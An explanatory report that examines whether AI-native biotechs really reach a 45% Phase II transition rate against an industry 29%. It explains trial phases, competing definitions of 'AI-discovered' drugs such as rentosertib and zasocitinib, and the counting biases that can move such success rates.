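# AI-native biotechs, Phase II success rates and the $46 billion in AI drug deals

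## The report and how new drugs are tested

An AI-native biotech is a drug company that built its research around artificial intelligence from the start, rather than adding AI tools later. A program is one drug in development for one disease. Phase II is the second of three stages of human testing, and the first in which researchers look for signs that the drug helps patients. The Phase II transition rate is the share of programs finishing or leaving Phase II that move on to the next stage. In a November 2026 report, analysts calculated that this rate was 45% for AI-native biotechs and 29% across the drug industry, but warned that the data are limited.

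Investment and licensing deals in AI drug discovery reached $46 billion in the first half of 2026. The announced total for such a deal, called its headline value, often combines an upfront payment, which the buyer makes at signing, with milestone payments, which fall due only if a drug reaches an agreed stage of development, approval or sales. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States, has counted more than 1,500 AI-related submissions. Submissions are filings by drug developers, such as requests to start human trials or applications for approval.

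The November 2026 report's publisher and exact date are unknown, as are the number of programs behind the 45% and the criteria its analysts used to place companies in the AI group. It is also unclear whether the $46 billion and the 1,500 submissions come from the same report or from separate sources. The submission count presumably comes from the FDA, whose officials have described a rise in filings that use AI together with real-world evidence (data from ordinary medical care). *DIA*, an account by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, covers their remarks at an industry meeting in Philadelphia.

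PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private investment, is a plausible publisher of the report. It issued a report on AI in drug development on 12 November 2025, which circulates in a Chinese repost as *药物研发中的人工智能* ("Artificial intelligence in drug development"), and an update a year later would fit the date. PitchBook also used the same term and benchmark in a year-end report, apparently from December 2025, which gave AI-native biotechs a Phase II success rate of 40% against an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, which the consultants Meier, Markey and van Langen wrote for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), also describes its subject as the pipelines of AI-native biotech companies.

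PitchBook may have had little data to work with. At the time of its earlier figures, AI-focused biotechs had completed only ten clinical trials, according to BioSpace. If all ten were Phase II trials, a 40% success rate would mean four successes, and success in an eleventh trial would raise the rate to 45%. There is no evidence that the November 2026 figure arose this way, but nobody can rule it out without the sample size. PitchBook also may not have counted the ten trials itself. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes a BCG analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached human trials, with success rates of 80% to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. PitchBook's percentages match BCG's in both phases, so the two firms may have drawn on the same trials.

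AI-native biotechs raised money in 2024 at a median valuation of $78 million, compared with $40 million for biopharma companies generally, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI may be the key to reigniting VC interest in biotech*, which reports PitchBook's research. Part of the case for investors paying nearly double is that these companies' drugs are expected to fail less often in trials.

### From a target to a drug candidate

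Drug development usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body that the drug is meant to act on, most often a protein. Biologists pick a target because evidence links it to a disease. For example, people with a certain gene variant may fall ill more often, or diseased tissue may contain too much of the protein. Even when the evidence is strong, researchers don't know whether changing the target's activity will make patients better until they test it in patients.

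Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target. They typically screen a large collection of compounds, take the few that show some effect, and alter their structure over many rounds. Each new version has to bind the target strongly without binding similar proteins, and it has to survive in the body long enough to work. Improving one of these properties often makes another worse, which is a large part of why the search takes years. The resulting molecule is the preclinical candidate.

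Estimates of how long this takes depend on which steps they include. Projects usually take two and a half to four years to produce a preclinical candidate, according to a survey by the contract research company ICON that BioSpace cites. The venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners writes in *Building biology-native data infrastructure for the AI era* that getting from a target to a candidate ready for human trials often takes more than five years. This longer estimate includes more of the biology at the beginning and the safety work at the end.

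Researchers test the candidate's safety largely in animals, normally one rodent species and one other. They find out which organs it harms and at what dose, and how quickly the body absorbs and clears it. They use the results to work out a starting dose for people. In the United States the developer then files an investigational new drug application with the FDA, and the first trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects.

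Researchers use AI mainly in these early steps, to find targets, design molecules, and predict how a molecule will behave before anyone makes it. An AI-discovered drug is one whose target or structure came from substantial use of AI. Companies most often report a gain in speed. Insilico, an AI drug developer, took 12 to 18 months per project to reach 22 preclinical candidates, according to the ICON figures in BioSpace.

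An early example of that gain is DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that targets a receptor for serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. The Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and the British AI company Exscientia announced in January 2020 that it had entered Phase I. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor of AI software to drug companies, the two companies said the exploratory research had taken under 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. All of the time they saved came before the first human dose. They still had to run the trials, and a trial in patients lasts as long as it takes to enroll people, treat them and see what happens.

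### The three phases of human testing

The table gives the FDA's typical figures for each phase, taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a site that follows drugs made with AI.

| Stage | People in the trial | Typical length | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | Several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | About 33% |
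| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | About 25% to 30% |

Most Phase I trials enroll healthy volunteers, although cancer drugs are usually tested in patients from the start because of their toxicity. Doctors begin with a low dose and raise it step by step. A drug can pass Phase I without helping to treat the disease, since the trial's main purpose is to learn whether people tolerate it and at which doses.

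Phase II tests whether a drug works in patients who have the disease. Researchers often compare these patients with a second group who receive a placebo or the standard treatment. They judge the trial by its endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage, a score for skin symptoms or a test of lung function. They choose the endpoint in advance because a trial produces dozens of measurements, and one or two will look good by luck. Developers also usually use Phase II to choose the dose for the last stage of testing.

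Phase III repeats the comparison on a much larger scale, to confirm the benefit and to catch side effects too rare to show up among a few hundred people. It is normally the most expensive stage by far. The developer then applies for approval, and FDA staff examine the full record of laboratory, animal and human data. They aim to complete a standard review of a new drug within ten months after the agency formally accepts the application.

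Estimates of the time and cost of developing a new drug vary. IntuitionLabs gives 10 to 15 years and $2 billion to $3 billion. A rule of thumb in the Chinese industry, the "three tens", is ten years, $1 billion and a 10% chance of success, according to *AI主导设计的创新药何时上市* (2026), an article on the financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) about when AI-designed drugs will reach the market. Much of the spread in cost comes from how accountants treat failures. An estimate that includes spending on failed drugs is far higher than one that counts only spending on the successful drug.

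AI has not yet shortened drug development for the industry as a whole. IQVIA (2026), a health data company that reviews drug development every year, found that end-to-end timelines had lengthened again, matching the longest of the past decade. Success rates held steady.

### Why most programs stop in Phase II

By the FDA's percentages, about half of all failures happen in Phase II. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 70 go on to Phase II and about 23 of those to Phase III, where six or seven succeed. Phase I therefore removes 30 drugs, Phase II about 47 and Phase III about 16. A smaller share of drugs gets through Phase III than Phase II, but Phase III removes fewer drugs because far fewer reach it.

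Phase II looks even worse in PitchBook's industry figures. BioSpace reports them as a success rate of 40% to 65% in Phase I, 29% in Phase II and about 8% overall. These rates imply that between 42% and 69% of the drugs that enter Phase III pass both the trial and the review. Phase II has the lowest pass rate of any stage, but whether it removes the most drugs depends on the Phase I rate. At 65%, Phase I removes 35 of every 100 drugs and Phase II about 46, but at 40%, Phase I removes 60 and Phase II about 28.

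The main reason is that Phase II is the first real test of the hypothesis behind the drug. A molecule can bind its target as intended and cause no harm in animals or volunteers, yet fail to help patients because the target matters less to the disease than biologists believed. Animal experiments only partly predict this failure. Mice do not naturally develop Alzheimer's disease or most other conditions that drug companies work on, so researchers induce something similar in them, and a drug that relieves the induced condition may not help people with the actual disease. Animal experiments predict safety in people somewhat better, which helps explain why Phase I is easier to pass.

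A company may also stop developing a drug after Phase II for financial reasons. Because Phase III costs so much, the company decides at the end of Phase II whether to commit to it. It may drop a drug that works a little but not well enough to compete, or it may run short of funds. Such a program counts against the transition rate just as a failed trial does.

This is why a Phase II figure attracts more attention than figures for speed. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase II to a slow, single-lane toll booth, where a faster car reaches the queue sooner and then waits with everyone else. On this view, AI that only produces candidates more quickly will lengthen the queue. Pearlman draws on the venture investor Bruce Booth, a believer in AI for biology, who expects the coming abundance of candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problem in the near term. A true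 rise in the Phase II success rate from 29% to 45% would let more drugs through. If 70 of 100 drugs reach Phase II, about 20 go on to Phase III at the lower rate and about 31 at the higher one.

The size of the rise depends on the baseline, and the sources give different ones. The industry benchmark in the November 2026 report is 29%, the FDA's figure is about 33%, and ProMarket puts the industry's usual rate at around 40%, which would leave the AI-native companies only five points ahead.

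Few AI-discovered drugs have advanced far enough in trials to show whether AI improves success rates. The consulting firm L.E.K. counts more than 100 drugs in development worldwide that AI discovered or helped develop, according to 东方财富网. Some 60% to 70% of them are in Phase I and 25% to 30% in Phase II, with very few in Phase III. That means roughly 30 drugs are in Phase II, most without a final result. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, which is due for an FDA decision in early 2027, though whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed.

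## Which companies and drugs count as AI

People disagree about zasocitinib partly because there is no agreed definition of an "AI-discovered" drug. Charlotte Deane, a professor of structural bioinformatics at Oxford, makes this point in Human Progress' *How AI uncovers new ways to tackle difficult diseases*, and adds that humans were heavily involved in every example to date.

The label "AI" can describe a company, a drug or a trial. An AI-native company may own drugs it found without AI, and a long-established company may own a drug designed by AI. Either may use AI to run a trial, for instance to find suitable patients, even if the drug was discovered without AI. Success in that trial would not be evidence that AI designs better drugs.

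*AI in Drug Development*, PitchBook's November 2025 report (Riccio, 2025), describes three kinds of startups, which develop their own AI-discovered drugs, sell discovery services or software, or use AI in clinical trials. The report separates AI-native drug developers from "AI-enabled pharma tools & services", companies whose main business is not developing their own drugs. This second group accounted for 62.5% of the 135 venture deals in AI drug development over the previous 12 months.

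Kazimi (2026), in *Evolving Drug Discovery*, objects that the phrase "AI drug discovery" lumps together very different organizations. Kazimi runs Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, and would divide these organizations into tool builders such as Isomorphic Labs, companies that discover drugs, and companies that take drugs through late trials and sell them. Kazimi puts Nimbus in the second group, calling it "fundamentally a drug discovery company".

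### How the main counts define AI

If PitchBook published the November 2026 report, it may have kept its definition of an AI-native biotech from a year earlier. According to BioSpace, that definition was a company that uses AI as a foundational technology. The definition applies to companies, so taken literally it covers every drug an AI-native company develops, however it obtained the drug. It is also open to judgment, because "foundational" could refer to a company's founding idea, its software or the way it runs most of its projects.

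BCG's analysts considered both the company and AI's role in the drug. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-native biotechs and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney disease research. They included existing drugs for which AI had found a new use and compounds aimed at targets that AI had found, as well as small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had discovered. A molecule that chemists designed by hand could qualify if AI had found its target.

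IQVIA classifies AI use by individual drug program. Its analysts looked at small drug developers, which they call emerging biopharma companies, and counted only programs in which they had verified the use of AI. They compared these with programs at similar companies that had not used it. The largest share of the AI programs used AI to design the molecule, typically for a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, and a handful used it for both. The rest used it for indication selection, which means choosing the disease or the subset of patients for a drug.

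Even IQVIA does not fully separate programs that use AI from companies built around it. Its research director, Alex Roland, attributes the early results to smaller, "AI-native" companies that built their technology and research strategy together from the start. But the analysts selected programs for their use of AI, and a small company can use AI on one program without being built around the technology.

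### Rentosertib and REC-4881

Rentosertib is the clearest case of an AI-discovered drug, because both its target and its molecule came from AI. It is Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico's software analyzed several kinds of molecular data from patients' tissue and picked out an enzyme called TNIK as the target, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review of the field. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to a lead investigator, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

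Insilico then used a generative adversarial network to propose molecules that would block TNIK. One program in the network generates new structures while a second tries to tell them apart from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more realistic structures. Insilico combined this with reinforcement learning, which rewards software for results with the desired properties. Scientists still had to make and test the molecules. Finding the target and optimizing the molecule took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

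REC-4881, by contrast, began as a cancer treatment that Takeda, a large Japanese drug company, developed under the name TAK-733. The compound blocks MEK, a pair of enzymes that pass growth signals inside cells. Recursion, an AI-native company, was looking for a treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which large numbers of polyps grow in the bowel. Most patients have a fault in a gene called APC.

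Recursion's platform takes microscope images of human cells on a very large scale and uses deep learning to detect changes in their appearance. Its scientists shut down the APC gene in cells and looked for compounds that made the cells look healthy again. One was REC-4881, an existing molecule that Recursion licensed from Takeda. Its target, MEK, was already familiar in cancer. Recursion used AI to match the drug to the disease. REC-4881 qualifies as an AI-repurposed drug under BCG's definition and as indication selection under IQVIA's, but a count limited to molecules designed by AI would exclude it.

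Repurposing also affects a drug's chances in trials. Takeda had already given the compound to cancer patients, so Recursion knew something about its safety before starting. A count that includes many repurposed drugs should show a high Phase I success rate for that reason alone.

### The dispute over zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is a psoriasis pill that blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive inflammation. TYK2's active site is almost identical to those of the other three enzymes in its family, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3. Older drugs that block several of the four carry risks of heart problems and blood clots. Nimbus wanted a molecule that would block TYK2 without blocking the other three.

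Schrödinger, Nimbus's software partner, gives the fullest account of the work in *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024). The two companies began in 2016 by targeting TYK2's active site. They relied on free energy perturbation, which simulates the forces between atoms to calculate how changing a molecule affects how strongly it binds. They drew up 4,000 candidate molecules and scored them for solubility and for binding to TYK2 and the related enzymes. Chemists then made the best 46, and nine met the project's criteria.

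Around the same time, scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb confirmed that a drug could block TYK2 selectively by binding to a different part of the enzyme, its regulatory region. Nimbus and Schrödinger switched to that site. They used computer models of the region to screen 2.4 million commercially available compounds and found three promising types of structure. They pursued one partly because it resembled a structure that Bristol Myers Squibb had published. Within two years of the switch they had the molecule that became zasocitinib, and Takeda had bought the program by February 2023.

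Schrödinger describes these methods as physics-based and mentions neither AI nor machine learning. Takeda's program leader, Graham Heap, calls the same work "AI assisted design" in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, and says AI greatly increased the number of compounds the chemists could design and screen. *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a review of drugs for ulcerative colitis, calls zasocitinib "AI-designed" without qualification.

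Nimbus is more reserved about the AI label. It combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, according to AIAIAI.FYI. But its head of research and development, Peter Tummino, declined to call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug" when he spoke to the trade publication PharmaVoice, pointing out that the compound dates from 2020. His reluctance is more credible because Nimbus could expect good publicity from the label.

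Much of the disagreement is about whether physics-based simulation is AI. Machine learning finds patterns in past data to predict new cases, whereas free energy perturbation calculates its answer from a physical model. Zasocitinib counts as an AI drug if AI includes any advanced computation, but if the definition requires machine learning, the answer depends on how much machine learning contributed, which is unclear. Kazimi asks whether AI is truly new or just a more compelling name for computational methods that drug hunters have used for years.

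The published history best supports calling zasocitinib a computationally designed drug for a known target. AI did not find TYK2, and Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown that the protein's regulatory region was a good place to target. Any claim that the molecule was AI-discovered would have to rest on machine learning that the most detailed account does not mention.

### When the owner and the origin do not match

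Some lists of AI-first drug companies include Roivant Sciences, which built much of its pipeline by acquiring other companies' drugs. One of these is tapinarof, a psoriasis cream that a Roivant subsidiary bought from GSK. Its active ingredient is a substance that bacteria make naturally, and AI played no part in its discovery. The FDA has approved tapinarof, so a count of every drug at the listed companies would include an approved "AI" medicine. The claim that no AI-discovered drug has full approval is true only if "AI-discovered" means that the drug itself came from AI.

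Exscientia, an AI company, and Sumitomo, a conventional drug maker, discovered the obsessive-compulsive disorder drug DSP-1181 together. An analyst who sorts drugs by owner could credit it to Sumitomo and place it in the industry benchmark, where its result would count against the AI group. More such drugs are likely as large companies build up their own AI. Kazimi notes that Bristol Myers Squibb and Eli Lilly are both investing in dedicated computing infrastructure for it.

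A drug can also change owners during development. Nimbus reported zasocitinib's Phase II results in November 2022, a few months before Takeda took over the program. A count by company needs a rule for which owner to credit.

The table applies the three known definitions to these cases as they are worded. The analysts may have decided individual cases differently.

| Drug | PitchBook: AI-native company | BCG: AI-native company and AI-discovered drug | IQVIA: verified AI use at a small company |
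|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REC-4881 (Recursion) | Yes | Yes, as a repurposed drug | Yes, as indication selection |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, then Takeda) | Only if Nimbus is AI-native | Only if Nimbus is AI-native and its methods count as AI | Only if its methods count as AI and Nimbus is treated as the owner |
| Tapinarof (Roivant) | Only if Roivant is AI-native | No | No |
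| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Only if credited to Exscientia | Only if credited to Exscientia | Only if credited to Exscientia |
| Ordinary drug from an ordinary company, in a trial run with AI | No | No | No |

If PitchBook's percentages do rest on BCG's drugs, they reflect BCG's stricter test, whatever PitchBook's own definition allows.

### How the definition moves a success rate

The following ten drugs are fictional. All have finished Phase II, and each belongs to an AI-native company, has a target or molecule that AI found, or both.

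| Drug | AI-native owner? | AI found the target or molecule? | Phase II result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| B | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| C | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| D | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| E | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| F | Yes | No | Passed |
| G | Yes | No | Passed |
| H | Yes | No | Failed |
| I | No | Yes | Failed |
| J | No | Yes | Failed |

An analyst who counts by company includes drugs A to H. Four of these eight passed, a success rate of 50%. An analyst who counts by drug leaves out F, G and H, which the companies acquired elsewhere, and adds I and J, which belong to large drug makers. Two of these seven passed, a rate of 29%. The first analyst would report that AI companies do far better than the industry benchmark, while the second would report that AI drugs do no better than the benchmark.

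Counting by company can also give the lower rate. If F and G had failed and I and J had passed, the rate would be 25% by company and 57% by drug.

So few drugs are counted that including or excluding one can noticeably change the success rate. BCG's Phase II rate of 40% is based on four successes among ten drugs. Zasocitinib passed Phase II, and if it were one of the four, removing it would lower the rate to 33%. An analyst who decides which drugs count as AI after seeing the results can shift the rate without meaning to, so the definition should be fixed in advance, like a trial's endpoint.

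The definition also determines how many of the counted drugs rely on new biology. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarizes an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programs address established biology. Such programs are less likely to run into problems with safety or with how the body handles the drug, which helps them more in Phase I than in Phase II. A count dominated by drugs like zasocitinib mainly tests whether AI can help make a better molecule for a known target. Rentosertib also tests whether AI can find a good target, which is much riskier.

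### Broad and narrow labels

One argument for a broad label is that AI can help at many points in drug development. AI may contribute more to a drug by finding its target than by refining its molecule, so a definition limited to molecule design would miss some of the most ambitious uses. AI can also improve decisions that a drug's official history doesn't record. Kazimi writes that one team at Nimbus built a model in nine days to predict how acidic or basic its compounds would be, and used it to fix a design problem linked to heart safety. Chemists there increasingly use predictive models to decide which compounds to make. Counting by company would capture the combined effect of many such decisions. It also includes more drugs and doesn't require access to laboratory records.

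Drug developers increasingly use AI software for routine assistance. If that is enough for a drug to count as AI, nearly every new drug will soon qualify, leaving few drugs without AI for comparison. A broad definition can also lead people to credit AI with the success of a drug like tapinarof.

Under a narrow definition, a drug counts only if AI did something identifiable, such as finding the target or designing the molecule. This tests the technology more fairly but leaves few drugs to count. IQVIA acknowledges that its vetted group is relatively small. The evidence also comes largely from the companies, which have reason to emphasize AI while raising money and to play it down after a failure.

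The broad count is reasonable for an investor choosing between companies, who buys a share in everything a company does, including its skill at acquiring other people's drugs. The narrow count is a better guide to whether AI produces better medicines, especially if it records what AI did for each drug. The 45% in the November 2026 report is for AI-native biotechs, and it is unknown how many of their programs involved AI-discovered drugs.

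## What counts as success in Phase II

The 45% and 29% in the November 2026 report appear to be transition rates, a measure that IQVIA calls standard in the industry. For the programs that left Phase II during a set period, the formula is:

Phase II transition rate = programs advanced ÷ (programs advanced + programs stopped)

The success rate is the number of programs that advanced divided by the number that either advanced or stopped. Programs still in Phase II are not counted. If 9 programs advanced and 22 stopped, the rate is 9 ÷ 31, or 29%. If 9 advanced and 11 stopped, it is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%.

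A program normally counts as advancing when its developer starts a Phase III trial. Some developers run a combined Phase II/III trial, which analysts usually treat as Phase III. Many split Phase II into a small early trial, Phase IIa, and a larger one to choose the dose, Phase IIb. A program that moves from IIa to IIb is still in Phase II. It is unknown whether the 45% figure is based on these conventions.

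### Advancing, meeting an endpoint and winning approval

The transition rate records a company's decision, which may not match the trial's result. In 2017 the Japanese company Eisai announced that lecanemab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, had missed its main Phase II endpoint, a score of dementia symptoms after 12 months. The results at 18 months looked better, so Eisai went on to Phase III, and the FDA approved the drug in 2023. The transition rate therefore includes lecanemab among Phase II successes, although a count of trials that met their endpoints would not.

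A drug can also meet its endpoint and never enter Phase III. Suppose a cancer pill shrinks tumors as much as its developer hoped, but a rival's equally good drug reaches the market first. The developer may decide its pill would not sell and cancel Phase III. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper from the data company Citeline, names lack of market potential as a leading reason for dropping drugs. The problem is acute in cancer, where many companies pursue similar drugs and only the most distinctive have reasonable commercial prospects.

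*Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure*, a position paper on trial design, describes a successful Phase II program as one that gives the developer enough evidence either to proceed or to stop without fear of stopping too soon. By that standard, a trial that shows that a drug doesn't work is a success, even though it lowers the transition rate.

A completed trial usually means one that ran to its planned end, whatever the result. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) call a trial completed only if it concluded and met its objectives, and they count the program as a success only if the developer then goes on to the next phase. BioSpace reported that AI-focused biotechs had completed ten trials by late 2025, but that count does not show how many programs advanced.

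Some analysts calculate success rates for trials instead of programs, and one program may involve several trials. Citeline (2026) gives an average success rate of 42% in diseases with at least 25 positive trials, up from 31% in 2024. The 42% rate is close to the AI-native figure, but it is for trials rather than programs, and only in diseases where many trials had succeeded.

In the industry data behind the 29% figure, only about half of the programs that advance to Phase III reach the market.

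### The source of the 29%

The 29% probably comes from a 2021 study by BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, with the data company Informa and the analytics firm QLS. The study put the Phase II transition rate at 28.9% for 2011 to 2020. It also estimated that a drug entering Phase I has a 7.9% chance of winning approval, close to the roughly 8% that PitchBook uses. This evidence is only circumstantial, because the source that the November 2026 report cites for its benchmark is unknown.

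The study uses Biomedtracker, a commercial database whose staff follow drug programs over many years. According to BIO's previous edition of the study, a transition occurs when a drug moves into the next phase or its developer suspends it. The success rate is the share of transitions in which the drug moved on.

Analysts have repeated the calculation with the same database for four periods.

| Period | Programs | Phase II transition rate | Chance of approval from Phase I |
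|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 7,372 | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| 2006–2015 | 7,455 | 30.7% | 9.6% |
| 2011–2020 | 9,704 | 28.9% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 10,954 | 28.0% | 6.7% |

The last row, Chancellor's update, is newer than the likely source of the 29%, but using it would widen the gap with the AI-native companies by only one percentage point.

Chancellor also finds that the Phase I success rate fell much more steeply, from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in recent years. Companies increasingly enroll patients in Phase I and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. The Phase II rate fell even though fewer weak drugs now reach that stage. Chancellor suggests that the causes include a growing share of cancer programs, the exhaustion of easier targets, and competition from the many good drugs already on sale.

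Chancellor also objects to treating a high success rate as the goal. A company could raise its rate by developing only close copies of existing drugs, which would do little for patients. A falling rate may mean companies are taking on harder diseases, such as Alzheimer's.

The odds differ greatly between diseases. In Chancellor's data, a drug entering Phase I for a blood disorder had a 19.1% chance of approval, compared with 4.7% in cancer and 4.5% in respiratory disease. Skin disease was near the top at 17.0%, so zasocitinib, for psoriasis, and rentosertib, for scarred lungs, come from opposite ends of the range. For Phase II alone, Wong and colleagues found success rates from 32.7% in cancer to 65.7% in cardiovascular disease, using a method that tends to give higher figures than BIO's.

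### Why other industry figures differ

The FDA's figure of about 33% appears in *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research that gives no source, period or method for it. It is close to the 32.4% for 2003–2011, so it may simply be an older figure. The guide's Phase III figure is harder to explain, because it has 25% to 30% of drugs moving on, while the Biomedtracker studies put the share at half or more.

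Counting rules can change the Phase II success rate by more than it has changed over time. Developers often test one drug in several diseases, and the studies in the table treat each disease as a separate program. Counting only the drug's lead indication, usually the disease for which it is furthest along, raises the Phase II rate in the 2003–2011 data from 32.4% to 39.5%, according to Wong and colleagues. They also cite a study of ordinary drug development, covering 1,316 drugs from 50 companies between 1993 and 2009, that counted only lead indications and found a Phase II rate of 45.0%. The November 2026 report gives the same rate for AI-native biotechs.

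It is not known which rule the November 2026 analysts used. Small companies can often afford to test a drug in only one disease, so a count of their programs may resemble a lead-indication count under either rule. If so, a benchmark near 40% might be fairer than 29%. ProMarket's baseline of around 40% could have come from a lead-indication count, but ProMarket does not explain it.

Analysts also differ in how they handle gaps in the records. Wong and colleagues traced programs through trial records from 2000 to 2015. When they found Phase I and Phase III trials for a program but no Phase II trial, they assumed it had passed Phase II, which added a success to the count. They did the same for drugs that skipped Phase II, such as Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

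Their published Phase II rate for all programs is 58.3%, but this looks like a mistake. The same number appears as the rate for infectious disease, and the average of their disease-group rates, weighted by number of programs, is about 49%. When they counted only the transitions they could observe, which is closer to BIO's method, the rate was 38.2%.

Single-year success rates fluctuate more than ten-year averages. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2024* (2024), success rates across clinical development rose in 2023 from historic lows to their highest level since 2018. Chancellor's ten-year average, which also ends in 2023, was still falling because it included the nine earlier years.

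### Programs still in progress

The formula leaves out unfinished programs because nobody knows how they will end. The omission has little effect on a ten-year rate for the whole industry, but it can badly distort the rate for a group of young companies.

If 20 programs enter Phase II on the same day, and 6 eventually advance while 14 stop, the success rate is 30%. The table shows what an analyst might find after two and a half years, depending on whether successes or failures take longer to settle.

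| When the analyst counts | Advanced | Stopped | Undecided | Transition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2.5 years, if successes settle first | 5 | 6 | 9 | 45% |
| After 2.5 years, if failures settle first | 2 | 10 | 8 | 17% |
| After every program has settled | 6 | 14 | 0 | 30% |

Successes may settle first because companies announce good news quickly and let weak programs linger, perhaps while they look for a partner. Or failures may settle first because a company can cancel a program in a day but needs many months to raise money for Phase III and prepare the trial. The industry as a whole has the same delays, but each year's count includes slow outcomes from old programs as well as quick outcomes from recent ones, so the distortion largely cancels out. It cancels out less in a young group, which has few old programs to balance its new ones.

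Rentosertib's Phase IIa results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, and the first patient in Phase III received a dose in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. An analyst who defined success as starting Phase III would not have counted rentosertib as a success during those 15 months. Such delays make the AI group's success rate look too low, while failures that companies never announce, which are harder to find, make it look too high.

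Wong and colleagues' software treats a program as stopped if 540 days pass after its last Phase II trial without a Phase III trial. This limit catches programs that companies abandoned without announcing it, but it can misclassify a slow success. Rentosertib may have come close to the limit or passed it, because its trial ended before its results appeared.

Statisticians can also use the timing of finished programs to estimate how unfinished ones will turn out. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* surveyed early trials of 113 treatment combinations. Only 15 (13%) had passed Phase II when the researchers collected their data. After allowing for combinations that might still advance, the researchers estimated that 24.9% would eventually pass (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 34.4%). Both percentages are shares of all the combinations, including those that stopped in Phase I,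 so they are not comparable with a Phase II transition rate. But they show that counting every unfinished program as a failure can nearly halve the measured success rate.

Many AI programs are unfinished. Of the 75 compounds in BCG's count, 67 were still in trials in 2023, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. In August 2026 the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported, without naming a source, that more than 173 AI-discovered programs were in human trials, with 56 in Phase II and 15 in Phase III. If these numbers are roughly right, more AI programs may be awaiting a Phase II decision than have had one. An analyst could avoid most of the bias by following every program that entered Phase II before a certain date until it reached a decision, but the group would be small because the companies are so young.

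### From Phase II to approval

To estimate a drug's chance of approval when it enters Phase I, analysts multiply the success rates of the separate stages. BIO's rates for 2011–2020 are 52.0% in Phase I, 28.9% in Phase II, 57.8% in Phase III and 90.6% at the FDA's review of the application:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%

Replacing the Phase II rate with 45% gives:

0.520 × 0.45 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.123, or 12.3%

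Companies must start human trials of about 13 drugs to get one approval at the first rate, and about eight at the second. Chancellor's newer rates give a similar improvement, from 6.7% to 10.7%.

The calculation assumes that success rates in the other stages stay the same, but the Phase III rate might fall. A company can raise its Phase II rate by advancing drugs on weaker evidence, and more of those drugs will then fail in Phase III. If the Phase III rate fell from 57.8% to about 37%, the chance of approval would return to 7.9%, and the companies would have paid for more of the most expensive trials. IQVIA found too few Phase III outcomes among AI-enabled programs to analyze, so there is no good evidence on whether the assumption holds.

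PitchBook was more optimistic in its December 2025 report. It estimated that the chance of approval could rise from about 8% to 18% if the early results for AI-native biotechs persist, according to BioSpace. Multiplying a Phase I rate of 85%, the middle of PitchBook's range for these companies, by its Phase II rate of 40% and BIO's later-stage rates gives almost the same figure, 17.8%.

Most of that increase comes from Phase I, so PitchBook's projection depends more on AI-native drugs continuing to pass early safety trials than on their Phase II results. Changing only the Phase I rate raises the chance of approval from 7.9% to 12.9%, while changing only the Phase II rate raises it to 10.9%.

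## Other counts of how AI drugs fare

PitchBook's analysts took the AI success rates in that projection from BCG's study, which Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published in *Drug Discovery Today* in June 2024. Many later statements about how often AI drugs succeed repeat the same figures, so the discussion still relies mainly on a few dozen trial results from before 2024.

### The BCG study

BCG's analysts checked how the 75 molecules in their count had fared by December 2023. Besides the four successes out of ten in Phase II, they found 21 successes among the 24 molecules that had completed Phase I, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The Phase I success rate was therefore 87.5%, though most accounts give a looser 80% to 90%.

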